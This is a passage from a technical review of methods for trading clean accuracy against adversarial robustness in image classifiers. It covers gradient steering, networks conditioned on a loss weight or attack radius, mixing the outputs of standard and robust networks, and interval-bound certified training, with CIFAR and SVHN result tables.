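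Later multi-task work mostly supports this. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) trained with fixed weights taken from specialised optimisers, and the results were competitive, although sometimes less stable. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) uses measurements such as the similarity of gradient lengths to choose good fixed weights without a compute-heavy search. Gradient measurements may be more useful for this than for changing every step.

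In translation, computing separate gradients for each task cut training speed from 11.5 to 4.8 steps per second, and Xin and colleagues got better results by using the extra computation for a larger network. This objection to separate gradients matters less in adversarial training, because the attack already takes up most of the time.

### Steering gradients in adversarial training

Waseda and colleagues tested directly whether removing gradient conflict helps. The conflict they studied is between the classification losses and AR-AT's penalty on differences between clean and attacked representations. They tried AR-AT's one-way gradient and its separate normalization layers, each alone and both together. The CIFAR-10 results follow, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

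| Network | Change | Gradient cosine | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 0.06 | 82.93% | 46.50% |
| ResNet-18 | One-way gradient | 0.68 | 82.47% | 45.21% |
| ResNet-18 | Separate normalization | 0.14 | 84.35% | 47.96% |
| ResNet-18 | Both | 0.59 | 85.51% | 49.30% |
| Wide network | None | 0.03 | 86.25% | 41.17% |
| Wide network | One-way gradient | 0.31 | 86.60% | 42.04% |
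| Wide network | Separate normalization | 0.01 | 87.13% | 47.31% |
| Wide network | Both | 0.23 | 88.27% | 47.98% |

On the ResNet-18, the one-way gradient nearly eliminated the conflict between gradients, but both accuracies fell. Separate normalization raised both accuracies on both networks while barely changing the cosine. The one-way gradient did help when combined with separate normalization, so conflict may matter, but the cosine between gradients is a poor predictor of which change will improve a network.

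PCGrad did better in a fair test of a related problem. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned networks against 21 kinds of attack, from small pixel changes to simulated fog. Over five runs, PCGrad had higher average robust accuracy than plain gradient averaging, by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on SVHN, with almost the same clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 difference is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be seed noise. PCGrad took 1.2 per cent more time than averaging, because the attacks take up most of the time in both methods.

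This is the best evidence here that steering can help adversarial training, but the conflict was between attacks, not between clean and robust loss. Also, the plain average used only one set of weights, and a different set might have closed a gap of this size.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, steer in nearly the opposite direction to CA-AT. Their method computes the clean gradient, the gradient on attacked images, and a third gradient on attacked images with the network's parameters also perturbed, as in AWP. It takes a small trial step along each and measures how far the attacked images move from the decision boundary. It then picks three coefficients that sum to 1 and are expected to give the best margins. They can be negative, and a setting R limits their size.

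The method almost always subtracts the clean gradient. At R = 0.8, the clean coefficient was negative in 58 per cent of minibatches in the first epoch, and soon in nearly all of them. If we count both attacked gradients as robust, a clean coefficient of −0.2 corresponds to λ = 1.2, which is outside the range of an ordinary sweep. Written as clean + λ · damage, this objective weights damage slightly more than the clean loss.

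Ye and colleagues also fixed the clean coefficient at several values and let the other two coefficients adapt. The results are averages over three seeds on CIFAR-10 with R = 1.

| Clean coefficient | Equivalent λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 84.91% | 55.53% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 83.27% | 56.44% |
| −0.1 | 1.1 | 81.81% | 57.12% |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 81.17% | 57.40% |
| −0.326, with all three fixed | 1.33 | 80.85% | 58.35% |
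| All three adaptive | varies | 81.19% | 58.95% |

The first four rows form an ordinary accuracy–robustness curve that continues past λ = 1. The last two are the most useful for judging fixed weights. Ye and colleagues averaged the coefficients the adaptive method used at its best checkpoints, then trained with those averages throughout. AWP alone has 56.48 per cent accuracy under PGD, so the fixed coefficients give about three quarters of the adaptive method's gain over AWP. Adapting them at every step adds 0.6 points, a small gain but well outside the seed noise.

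That gain disappears under AutoAttack, where the fully adaptive version reaches 50.71 per cent and AWP reaches 51.07. A smaller R works better. On CIFAR-100, R = 0.8 beats AWP by 3.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.8 points under AutoAttack, although each epoch takes 45 per cent longer. Ye and colleagues chose checkpoints by PGD accuracy on the test set and ran AWP at only one setting, so even this result could partly reflect a better position on a similar accuracy–robustness curve.

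Their measurements also suggest that the clean and attacked gradients rarely conflict outright. Over the last 50 epochs of one run at R = 1, the combined update pointed partly along the clean gradient in 99 per cent of minibatches, even though the clean coefficient was negative. The attacked gradients must therefore have pointed largely the same way as the clean one.

None of these experiments compares steering with a full sweep of λ while also tuning learning rates for both methods and running AutoAttack on every model. Two controls from *ExGrad* would make that comparison more informative. Ye and colleagues rescaled their updates to the length of AWP's. This changed accuracy under PGD by less than 0.4 points, which ruled out step length as the main cause of their gains. Rescaling CA-AT's updates in the same way would separate its effect from that of the learning rate. Retraining with λ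 fixed at the average CA-AT used would then show whether adjusting the balance at each step improves the curve or only selects a point on it.

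## One network that covers the whole curve

Every point on a swept accuracy–robustness curve needs its own adversarial training run. At about twelve times the compute of ordinary training per run, seven weights with three random seeds each would take as much compute as about 250 ordinary runs. Anyone who wants to change the balance later also has to store several networks and switch between them. Researchers have tried to avoid training and storing a network for each point by training one network that takes λ as an input, or by combining two finished networks, one accurate and one robust.

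### λ as an input

Once-for-All Adversarial Training (OAT), from Wang and colleagues, trains a single network at many weights. Each training step does the following for every image in the minibatch:

1. Draw λ at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.
2. Look up a code for that λ, a fixed list of 128 random numbers.
3. Feed the code to small added layers that scale and shift the network's features.
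4. Attack the image with PGD while the network has this λ as its input.
5. Compute the mixed loss at this λ and update the parameters.

An added layer follows each batch normalization layer and turns each feature channel h into γh + β, where two small networks compute γ and β from the code. With γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a value of 2 becomes 1.1. The network could therefore learn to scale down fragile features as λ rises, much as a larger T did in the toy problem.

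At test time the user picks λ, and the same parameters give a different classifier for each value, including values not used in training. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, OAT did about as well as separately trained networks, or better, at six new values of λ between 0.15 and 0.9. Training with λ drawn from the whole range between 0 and 1 changed the accuracies by at most 0.2 points and took 10 per cent more epochs. Encoding λ helps a little, since feeding it in as a plain number lowered the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about a point.

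OAT can't reach a lower mixed training loss than an ideal sweep, which trains a separate network to the minimum at each λ. Once λ is fixed, γ and β are constants, and the adjustable scale and shift that a batch normalization layer already has for each channel could absorb them. Each setting of an OAT network is therefore equivalent to an ordinary network of the same architecture. OAT can still do better in practice, because real training runs stop short of the minimum and a lower training loss doesn't guarantee higher test accuracy.

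### Why λ = 0 needs its own statistics

The first version of OAT performed much worse than separately trained networks. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to batch normalization, which keeps running averages of each channel's mean and variance for use at test time. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, each with a fixed loss weight λ, and plotted these averages for the last batch normalization layer. The averages for all the nonzero values of λ largely overlapped, but those for λ = 0 were far from the rest, even from those for λ = 0.1.

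A network with one shared set of averages tended to fit either clean images or attacked ones. On SVHN, changing λ had hardly any effect. Robust accuracy stayed between 61.81 and 62.62 per cent as λ went from 0.1 to 1, and clean accuracy stayed below 94 per cent.

Wang and colleagues fixed this by giving the network two sets of batch normalization layers, one for λ = 0 and one for every other value. Unlike AR-AT, OAT sends clean and attacked images through the same set whenever λ is above zero. When they instead kept the shared layers and left λ = 0 out of training, the results on CIFAR-10 were within half a point of those from separate networks, which supports their diagnosis. But the maximum clean accuracy was lower, at 91.5 per cent instead of 93.1.

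With two sets of layers, the SVHN network ranged from 94.43 per cent clean and 62.16 per cent robust accuracy to 97.07 and 37.32 per cent. On average, it lost 9.4 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained. Choosing between these two settings by a fair coin toss would give 95.75 per cent clean accuracy and at least 49.74 per cent robust accuracy against an attacker with one attempt, without a second network. Changing the odds would give the other points on the straight line between the two settings, so an intermediate λ is worth using only if its result lies above that line. Wang and colleagues plot the intermediate results but don't list the values. They have released the trained models, though, so checking this would take little compute.

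On SVHN, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (another set of photographs), OAT's curves were close to those of separately trained networks and sometimes above them. They were sometimes higher probably because the separate runs had not fully converged or because sharing parameters reduced overfitting.

The robust accuracies come from weak attacks. The main results use the same seven-step PGD as training, and the extra tests on SVHN use 20-step PGD, a ten-step attack with momentum and a one-step attack. I expect AutoAttack would lower robust accuracy most at the clean end of the curve. At λ = 0 the loss gives robustness no weight, and ordinary networks have almost none at 8/255, yet OAT's robust accuracy was 37.32 per cent. Some of that may be real robustness carried over through the shared parameters, but PGD alone isn't enough to tell how much.

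Wang and colleagues also trained a version that lets the user choose how many of each layer's channels to run. At three quarters of full width on CIFAR-10, its most robust setting beat a comparable network with a fixed balance by 0.67 points in clean accuracy and 1.34 points in robust accuracy. The layers that take in λ add only about 1.7 per cent to the computation.

### Adding noise to the weights

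Kundu, Pedram and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-Off*, found that OAT's accuracy can depend heavily on which values of λ it trains with. On CIFAR-10, changing the set of values moved clean accuracy by up to 11 points and robust accuracy by up to 22. Wang and colleagues had found almost no difference between two sets on SVHN, but those sets differed only in that one also included 0.6 and 0.8.

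Their own method, FLOAT, drops the added layers and changes the network's parameters directly. Each weight w in a layer becomes

w + λ · s · n

where n is random noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights, and s is a scale that training adjusts for each layer. During training λ is either 0 or 1. Half of each minibatch is clean and goes through the network without noise, while the other half is attacked and goes through the noisy version. The two halves count equally in the loss and have separate batch normalization layers.

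λ is not a loss weight in FLOAT. The two ends correspond to training on the clean loss alone and on the robust loss alone, although they share parameters. To get a setting in between, the user shrinks the noise after training. Training never uses these settings, so there is no guarantee that they minimize any mixture of the losses.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 trained this way had 94.83 per cent clean and 22.52 per cent robust accuracy without noise, and 89.1 and 56.71 per cent with full noise. At intermediate settings, both FLOAT and OAT lose robustness abruptly where the network switches from one set of batch normalization layers to the other. The user can change the setting at which this switch happens but can't eliminate it. At a noise setting of 0.2, switching at 0.5 instead of 0 raised clean accuracy by an average of 4.95 points over five datasets and lowered robust accuracy by 12.37 points.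 Choosing at random between settings on either side of the switch would give average accuracies between theirs.

An epoch of OAT takes up to 1.43 times as long as one of FLOAT, and an epoch of plain PGD training takes up to 1.37 times as long. Like FLOAT, plain training has no added layers, so their absence can't explain all the time FLOAT saves. Much of the saving probably comes from attacking only half of each minibatch. By the same timings, one OAT run takes only slightly longer than training a single network, and so much less time than a sweep that trains a separate network for each tradeoff.

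FLOAT's noise makes its robustness harder to measure. In an earlier defence that injected noise, most of the apparent gain came from gradient masking. Kundu and colleagues tested FLOAT on CIFAR-10 with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized models, and it was still more robust than separately trained networks, with similar or better clean accuracy.

### The attack radius as an input

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* gives its network, called TCN, the training radius as an input instead of λ. TCN encodes the radius as a list of sines and cosines, which a small network uses to scale and shift each feature channel, as in OAT. During training, each image is attacked with a radius of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8/255, and the network receives the same radius. These additions increase the parameter count by 4.6 per cent and barely change the amount of computation.

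The main comparison sets the input to match the attack. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 then has 93.85 per cent accuracy on clean images and 45.16 per cent under PGD at 8/255. These figures come from different settings, so a user who doesn't know whether an image has been attacked can't get both. Each point on an accuracy–robustness curve requires the clean and robust accuracies at the same setting. The table gives both for three settings, alongside results for ordinary networks trained separately at the same radius.

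| Radius | TCN, clean | TCN, PGD at 8/255 | Separate network, clean | Separate network, PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.85% | 11.68% | 95.09% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 92.86% | 22.16% | 93.09% | 20.50% |
| 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% | 84.07% | 43.10% |

On this curve, TCN is better on both measures at 8/255, but under AutoAttack its robust accuracy there falls to 25.28 per cent, against 31.29 per cent for the separate network. With a wide network, the two figures are 24.47 and 37.51 per cent. TCN keeps a small lead at 1/255 and loses it from 2/255 upwards, although the paper's text says that it matches or beats the best separate network at every radius.

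Even the separate ResNet-18 is a weak baseline, since Waseda and colleagues got 42.42 per cent under AutoAttack from plain adversarial training of the same architecture. With TCN, one network can offer a range of trade-offs, but at 8/255 it is well short of a good robust network.

The paper also tests two larger shares of clean training images than the 20 and 33 per cent compared earlier. These are the CIFAR-10 results under PGD, again with the input matched to the attack.

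| Clean share | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, 8/255 | Wide network, clean | Wide network, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.08% | 43.45% | 94.19% | 48.27% |
| 33% | 92.77% | 44.85% | 94.56% | 46.63% |
| 43% | 93.85% | 45.16% | 94.35% | 45.36% |
| 50% | 93.62% | 44.23% | 94.91% | 43.71% |

In an ordinary network, a larger clean share would act like a smaller λ. In TCN, clean images train the setting for radius 0 and attacked images train the other settings, so the clean share changes how much of the training each setting gets, but not what it should learn. If the settings shared no parameters and training ran to convergence, the share would make no difference.

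The table therefore shows how much the settings compete for the shared parameters. On the wide network, going from 20 to 50 per cent lowers robust accuracy by 4.6 points and raises clean accuracy by 0.7 points. The ResNet-18 improves on both measures up to 43 per cent, so there is little sign of competition over that range. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 gains 4.2 points of clean accuracy between 20 and 50 per cent without reducing robust accuracy at 8/255.

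### Mixing the outputs of two networks

Someone who already has an accurate network and a robust one can get a range of trade-offs with no further adversarial training. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, run both networks on every image and average their probabilities:

p_mixed = (1 − α) · p_standard + α · p_robust

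The weight α applies to finished predictions, so it is not the λ of the mixed loss. Changing it takes no training at all.

It may seem odd that this survives an attack, since an attacker can easily make the standard network give a wrong label almost all the probability. But that adds at most 1 − α to the wrong label's score. If the robust network still prefers the right label by a margin of m, it contributes αm in the other direction. The mixture is therefore correct whenever α is at least 0.5 and

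m ≥ (1 − α) / α

At α = 0.7 the required margin is 0.43. Suppose that, under attack, the robust network assigns probability 0.90 to the right label and at most 0.05 to any wrong one. Its margin of 0.85 is large enough to keep the combined prediction correct, whatever the standard network outputs. On a clean image of a cat, suppose the robust network assigns 0.50 to "dog" and 0.30 to "cat", while the standard network assigns 1 to "cat". The combined scores are 0.35 for "dog" and 0.51 for "cat", so the standard network corrects the robust network's mistake.

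This works well only if the robust network has high confidence when it is right under attack and low confidence when it is wrong on clean images. Bai and colleagues measured the gap between its two highest class probabilities on CIFAR-10. The average gap was 0.774 for correct answers under AutoAttack and 0.434 for wrong answers on clean images, and the medians were 0.933 and 0.378. The standard network's confidence doesn't help detect an attack, because its average gap was 0.982 when it was right on clean images and 0.998 when it was wrong under PGD.

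Averaging the raw scores instead of the probabilities gave a worse curve. Scores have no upper limit, so the scores of an attacked standard network can outweigh those of the robust one at any α below 1.

Bai and colleagues compared the mixture, with a fixed α, to a TRADES sweep by mixing the sweep's two end models. Between those ends, the mixture's curve was well above the TRADES curve, and at one point it had about 92.5 per cent clean accuracy and 50 per cent accuracy under 20-step PGD. But the sweep had only two settings between its ends, and the mixture runs two networks while TRADES runs one.

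α can also vary with the image. A third network takes internal features from the other two as input and raises α when the image looks attacked. An attacker can try to fool this network too, so the attacks used to train it matter a great deal. On CIFAR-100, a version trained against PGD attacks that could not use its gradients had 83.99 per cent clean accuracy but only 23.54 per cent under AutoAttack. Training it against AutoAttack's versions of PGD raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 32.94 per cent and lowered clean accuracy to 80.90 per cent. An extra attack designed to lower α reduced the 32.94 per cent only to 32.80.

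*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) removes the third network. It replaces the standard network's probabilities with 1 for its top label and 0 for the rest. It also passes the robust network's scores through a formula with three adjustable numbers, which widens the gap between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. After one round of attacks on a small set of images, a grid search finds these numbers and α in seconds. The table gives CIFAR-100 results for both methods, both using the same pair of strong networks.

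| Model | Clean | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Parameters | Billion operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 91.38% | 0.00% | 233 million | 30.0 |
| Robust network | 75.22% | 42.67% | 267 million | 77.6 |
| Mixture with variable α | 85.21% | 38.72% | 567 million | 117.3 |
| *MixedNUTS* | 83.08% | 41.80% | 500 million | 107.6 |

Choosing at random between the two original networks would guarantee only 16.3 per cent robust accuracy at the first mixture's clean accuracy and 21.9 per cent at that of *MixedNUTS*. Both mixtures have much higher robust accuracy than this. The gains are smaller on CIFAR-10, where good robust networks are already accurate. On that dataset, *MixedNUTS* raises clean accuracy from 93.27 to 95.19 per cent and lowers robust accuracy from 71.07 to 69.71 per cent.

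The *MixedNUTS* result depends on a carefully designed attack, because a probability that is always 0 or 1 has no useful gradient. The attack therefore uses gradients from a smoother copy of the mixture. When the attack also had to follow the three-number formula exactly, measured accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 41.80 to 42.97 per cent, and the gradient-free Square Attack found 12 images that the other attacks had missed. With the better gradients, Square Attack found none, which is good evidence against gradient masking.

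Compared with the robust network alone, the mixture with variable α needs 51 per cent more computation per prediction and more than twice the parameters, while *MixedNUTS* needs 39 per cent more computation. A fairer comparison would be with a single robust network of the same total size. *MixedNUTS* reports that a TRADES network enlarged to match was no better than the original, but the enlarged network's training settings had not been tuned for its size.

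Much of the gain in the table also comes from the standard network's training on a large outside collection of photographs. Mixing has the advantage that it can use such a network, but this makes it unequal to compare with a sweep on CIFAR-100 alone.

### Averaging the parameters

Averaging the parameters of two networks, instead of their outputs, would leave a single network and no extra cost per prediction. With standard parameters θ_s and robust parameters θ_r, the user would choose t and run

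θ = (1 − t)θ_s + tθ_r

Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks usually fails because their hidden units may be in different orders. *MixedNUTS* notes that such methods generally need the same architecture and the same starting parameters, which rules out most pairs of finished networks. The averaged network also produces different features, so the running averages for batch normalization have to be recomputed.

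Combining the parameters of two networks trained for the purpose can work very well, as it did for Generalist in Levi and Kontorovich's comparison. On CIFAR-10, a mixture with variable α, built from an ordinary ResNet-18 and the standard TRADES network, had 91.51 per cent clean and 42.66 per cent robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was half a point higher than Generalist's, but its robust accuracy was ten points lower, and it needs three networks for each prediction.

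## Weighted losses in training for provable robustness

Even a strong attack can miss a damaging perturbation, so robust accuracy measured by attacks may be too high. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no allowed perturbation changes a correct prediction. Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the proof succeeds, and no attack at the same radius can reduce accuracy on the test set below that share.

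Adversarial training alone produces networks that are very hard to verify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a network with PGD on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. It had 88.67 per cent clean accuracy and 72.41 per cent under attack, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten test images in 1,000 seconds each. High verified accuracy requires a training loss that includes a bound a verifier could use, and changing the weight on that bound is another way to move along an accuracy–robustness curve.

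### A lower bound and an upper bound

The exact worst-case loss lies between two quantities that are easy to compute. The loss found by an attack is a lower bound, because the worst allowed input is at least as bad as the one the attack finds. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives an upper bound by calculating, layer by layer, an interval for each neuron that contains every value the neuron could take.

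Consider a network with one input x and two neurons, h₁ = max(2x, 0) and h₂ = max(x, 0). Its margin in favour of the right label is h₁ − h₂. If x = 1 and the radius is 0.5, the attacker can choose any x from 0.5 to 1.5, and IBP calculates

h₁ is between 1 and 3

h₂ is between 0.5 and 1.5

h₁ − h₂ is between 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and 3 − 0.5 = 2.5

For positive x the margin is 2x − x = x, so its true minimum is 0.5. IBP gives −0.5 because it combines the smallest h₁, which occurs at x = 0.5, with the largest h₂, which occurs at x = 1.5.

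| Estimate | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input (x = 1) | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Weak attack that stops at x = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.403 |
| True worst case (x = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| IBP | −0.5 | 0.974 |

The network is robust on this input, but IBP can't prove it because the lower bound on the margin is negative. With more than two labels, IBP computes a lower bound on the difference between the true label's score and each other label's score. The IBP loss is the cross-entropy of these lower bounds. The calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice.

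A network with the single neuron max(x, 0) would have the same margin, and IBP would find its minimum exactly. Training on the IBP loss therefore favours networks on which the bound is tight. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that large networks adapt in this way, given a suitable loss and training schedule. But keeping the bound tight restricts what the network can compute, which lowers its clean accuracy.

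Stronger verifiers can be used after training. CROWN tracks how each neuron depends on the input, so it would find the true minimum in the example. Branch and bound splits the problem whenever a neuron could be either on or off, and bounds each case separately. With unlimited time, it can determine whether each input is robust, but the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

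### Mixing the clean loss with the upper bound

Early IBP training used the familiar mixture with the IBP loss as the robust term:

(1 − λ) · clean + λ · IBP

Gowal and colleagues raised λ steadily from 0 to 0.5 during training while also raising the radius from zero to its final value. At radius zero, every interval is a single point and the IBP loss equals the clean loss, so training begins as ordinary training. Starting at the full radius would be unstable because the intervals widen from layer to layer.

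Each run with such a schedule produces one network, and so only one point on the accuracy–robustness curve. The final λ defines the objective, and the earlier values only affect which parameters training reaches. Papers often describe the schedule with a weight κ on the clean loss, so "κ from 1 to 0.5" means λ from 0 to 0.5.

CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the inner layers and CROWN's tighter bounds for the output. A second weight, which also changes during training, can shift the output bounds from CROWN back to IBP. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced the method, reports 73.81 per cent clean and 49.47 per cent verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a final λ of 0.5 and a training radius of 2.2/255. Its best verified accuracy for CROWN-IBP was 53.97 per cent at 2/255, with 71.52 per cent clean accuracy. The paper also found that plain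 IBP with λ = 1 throughout did not converge reliably when the radius rose quickly.

In 2021, Shi and colleagues dropped both moving weights, perhaps mistakenly, and relied on batch normalization, a special initialization and extra regularization to keep training stable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched over the starting and final weights together with the other training settings. With the settings they found, CROWN-IBP reached 76.78 per cent clean and 59.86 per cent verified accuracy at 2/255, both more than five points above the original results. The weight on the clean loss was among the most influential settings for IBP and CROWN-IBP, and the best IBP runs often used a higher weight than earlier work had.

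### Mixing the attacked loss with the upper bound

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, by De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, replaces the clean loss in the mixture with the attacked loss and keeps the weight constant instead of raising it with the radius. The weight α is the share of the IBP bound. Both terms estimate the robust loss, so λ is 1 for every α. Raising α from 0 to 1 moves the estimate from the lower bound to the upper bound.

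Let z_a be the margins on the attacked input, z_b the IBP lower bounds on the margins, and L the cross-entropy. The paper gives three ways to mix them:

CC-IBP mixes outputs: L( (1 − α)z_a + αz_b )

MTL-IBP mixes losses: (1 − α)L(z_a) + αL(z_b)

Exp-IBP mixes log-losses: L(z_a)^(1−α) · L(z_b)^α

In the two-neuron example, with an attack that finds the true worst case and α = 0.5, CC-IBP gives 0.693, MTL-IBP 0.724 and Exp-IBP 0.680. The MTL-IBP loss is always at least as large as the other two. Cross-entropy is convex in the margins, so the loss at an average of two sets of margins (CC-IBP) is at most the average of their losses (MTL-IBP). Exp-IBP is a weighted geometric mean of two positive losses, which never exceeds their arithmetic mean with the same weights.

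The difference can be very large. Suppose the attacked margin is 10, the IBP bound is −0.5 and α = 0.01. Mixing outputs gives a margin of 9.895 and a loss of about 0.00005, so training does almost nothing to improve the bound. Mixing losses gives a loss of 0.0098, nearly 200 times as much. MTL-IBP thus continues to train for provable robustness on inputs where the attack has clearly failed, and the same α has different effects in the three methods.

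An earlier method, SABR, moves between the same two bounds by running IBP on a small box around the attacked input instead of on the whole allowed region. In the example, a box a fifth of the full width covers x from 0.5 to 0.7. IBP then gives h₁ a minimum of 1 and h₂ a maximum of 0.7, so the margin is at least 0.3 and the loss is 0.554. The box can miss the worst input, so in general the SABR loss isn't an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

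### Results on CIFAR-10

The table compares the loss mixture with earlier results that the paper collected. Each pair of figures is clean accuracy followed by verified accuracy.

| Method | Network | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | Seven-layer ReLU network | 80.11%, 63.24% | 53.35%, 35.44% |
| IBP | ReLU network, twice as wide at 2/255 | 68.06%, 56.18% | 48.94%, 34.97% |
| AdvIBP | Best published network | 59.39%, 48.34% | 47.14%, 33.43% |
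| SortNet | Specialised 1-Lipschitz network | 67.72%, 56.94% | 54.84%, 40.39% |

MTL-IBP does much better than IBP at the smaller radius, even though the IBP network is wider. At 8/255, the gain is mostly in clean accuracy. SortNet is better on both measures at that radius because of its architecture rather than how the losses are weighted. The architecture guarantees that changing every input by at most ε changes each score by at most ε, so a prediction is provably safe whenever its margin exceeds 2ε.

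AdvIBP combines the attacked and IBP losses with a specialised optimiser, so its row shows how adjusting the gradients compares with tuning a fixed weight. The fixed weight performs far better, but the training recipe may explain much of the gap. The AdvIBP paper included an evenly weighted sum of the two losses as a baseline at 8/255, and IBP verified 26.22 per cent of images for it. MTL-IBP uses the same loss with the same α of 0.5, and IBP verifies 34.64 per cent. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to the baseline's stage-by-stage training and to their own initialization and regularization.

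They also put the clean loss back in place of the attacked loss, with a fixed but higher α. At 2/255, clean accuracy rose to 81.22 per cent but verified accuracy fell sharply to 36.09 per cent. At 8/255, clean accuracy was 55.62 per cent and verified accuracy 33.62 per cent, a modest move along the curve. The attacked loss is therefore much more important at the small radius, although a wider search over α might have narrowed the gap.

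The attack can take little compute. At 8/255, a one-step attack did slightly better than an eight-step one and showed no sign of the collapse that is common in one-step adversarial training. De Palma and colleagues suspect that the IBP term prevents it. At 2/255, they used eight steps and a larger attack radius of 4.2/255, while keeping IBP at 2/255. Because this attack can leave the allowed region, its loss is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the ordering of the two losses isn't guaranteed to hold for their best results at 2/255.

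### Sweeping α

De Palma and colleagues varied α and tested each network on the first 1,000 test images. MTL-IBP gave its best trade-offs between clean and verified accuracy at α between 0.001 and 0.01 for a radius of 2/255, and near 0.5 for 8/255. At the smaller radius, CC-IBP did best with α near 0.01 and Exp-IBP with α of about 0.1, though Exp-IBP was very sensitive to the exact value.

A weight as low as 0.004 works because training only has to make the network simple enough for the strongest verifier, branch and bound. For the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, IBP alone verifies none of the test images, the better of CROWN and IBP verifies 51.35 per cent, and branch and bound verifies 63.24 per cent. At 8/255, IBP alone verifies 34.64 per cent, and branch and bound adds less than a percentage point.

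Clean accuracy falls steadily as α rises, but verified accuracy can rise and then fall. The earlier argument about exact minimizers helps explain this. As α rises, the minimizer's IBP loss can't rise and its attacked loss can't fall, so the true worst-case loss, which lies between them, can move either way. When α is too low, the verifier runs out of time even though the network may be robust, and when α is too high, the network classifies fewer clean images correctly.

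Raising α towards 1 can therefore lower both clean and verified accuracy, even when every run reaches its minimum. In the results from Mao and colleagues at 2/255, pure IBP (α = 1) has 67.49 per cent clean and 55.99 per cent verified accuracy, while MTL-IBP has 78.82 and 64.41 per cent. Pure IBP is not Pareto optimal there, so lowering α from 1 can increase provable robustness.

### When a closer estimate doesn't help

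De Palma and colleagues tested choosing the α whose loss comes closest to the true worst-case loss, using images held out from the training set. They ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each score difference to get a much tighter upper bound on the worst-case loss, and compared the training losses with it on 100 images. They then retrained on all the training images at two values of α: the one with the lowest sum of clean loss and branch-and-bound loss, and the one whose training loss was closest to the branch-and-bound loss. The table gives clean and verified test accuracy.

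| Radius | Loss | Lowest validation loss | Closest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | α = 0.01: 79.95%, 63.70% | α = 0.003: 81.93%, 61.12% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | α = 0.007: 79.26%, 63.33% | α = 0.003: 79.86%, 62.43% |
| 2/255 | SABR | α = 0.01: 79.69%, 63.33% | α = 0.003: 81.48%, 60.01% |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | α = 0.5: 53.62%, 35.11% | α = 0.7: 51.45%, 35.29% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | α = 0.3: 57.15%, 33.84% | the same |
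| 8/255 | SABR | α = 0.4: 57.23%, 33.47% | α = 0.7: 51.95%, 35.01% |

Losses that overestimated the worst case did better on the validation criterion at the small radius, while losses that underestimated it did better at the large radius. A likely reason is that the loss determines which network training produces, in addition to measuring that network's robustness. An overestimate penalizes networks that are robust but hard to verify, which is useful when only verified robustness counts. At the large radius, 8/255, matching the worst case requires so much weight on IBP that clean accuracy drops sharply.

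This is good evidence against choosing α by how accurate the estimate is, but it doesn't show that the α with the closest estimate gives a bad network. Where the two choices differ, neither network is better on both measures, so they could be two points on the same curve. The reference loss is also an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so some of the estimates that fall below it at 8/255 may be closer to the true value than they appear.

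Tighter bounds can also make training worse. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, CROWN-IBP at 8/255 had 32.59 per cent verified accuracy, compared with 35.28 for plain IBP. According to earlier studies, this happens because tighter bounds produce a less smooth loss surface.

### Tuning on the test set

De Palma and colleagues chose the settings for their headline results on the evaluation sets, including the CIFAR-10 test set. They acknowledge this and say it seems to be standard practice. The bias from tuning α alone looks small. CC-IBP with α chosen on held-out images had 79.95 per cent clean and 63.70 per cent verified accuracy, compared with 80.09 and 63.78 per cent in the headline results. But the validation study reused the other settings, which had already been tuned on the test set.

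Kaulen and colleagues measured the effect of tuning every setting by running 300 training trials per method and keeping the Pareto front of clean and verified accuracy. At 2/255, the fronts tuned on the test set were better everywhere than those tuned on a validation set, and at 8/255 they were better almost everywhere. The validation set took up a fifth of the training images, so part of the gap may come from training on less data. When the researchers retrained the selected settings with three seeds, some no longer belonged on the front, as we would expect after picking the best of many noisy results.

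### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

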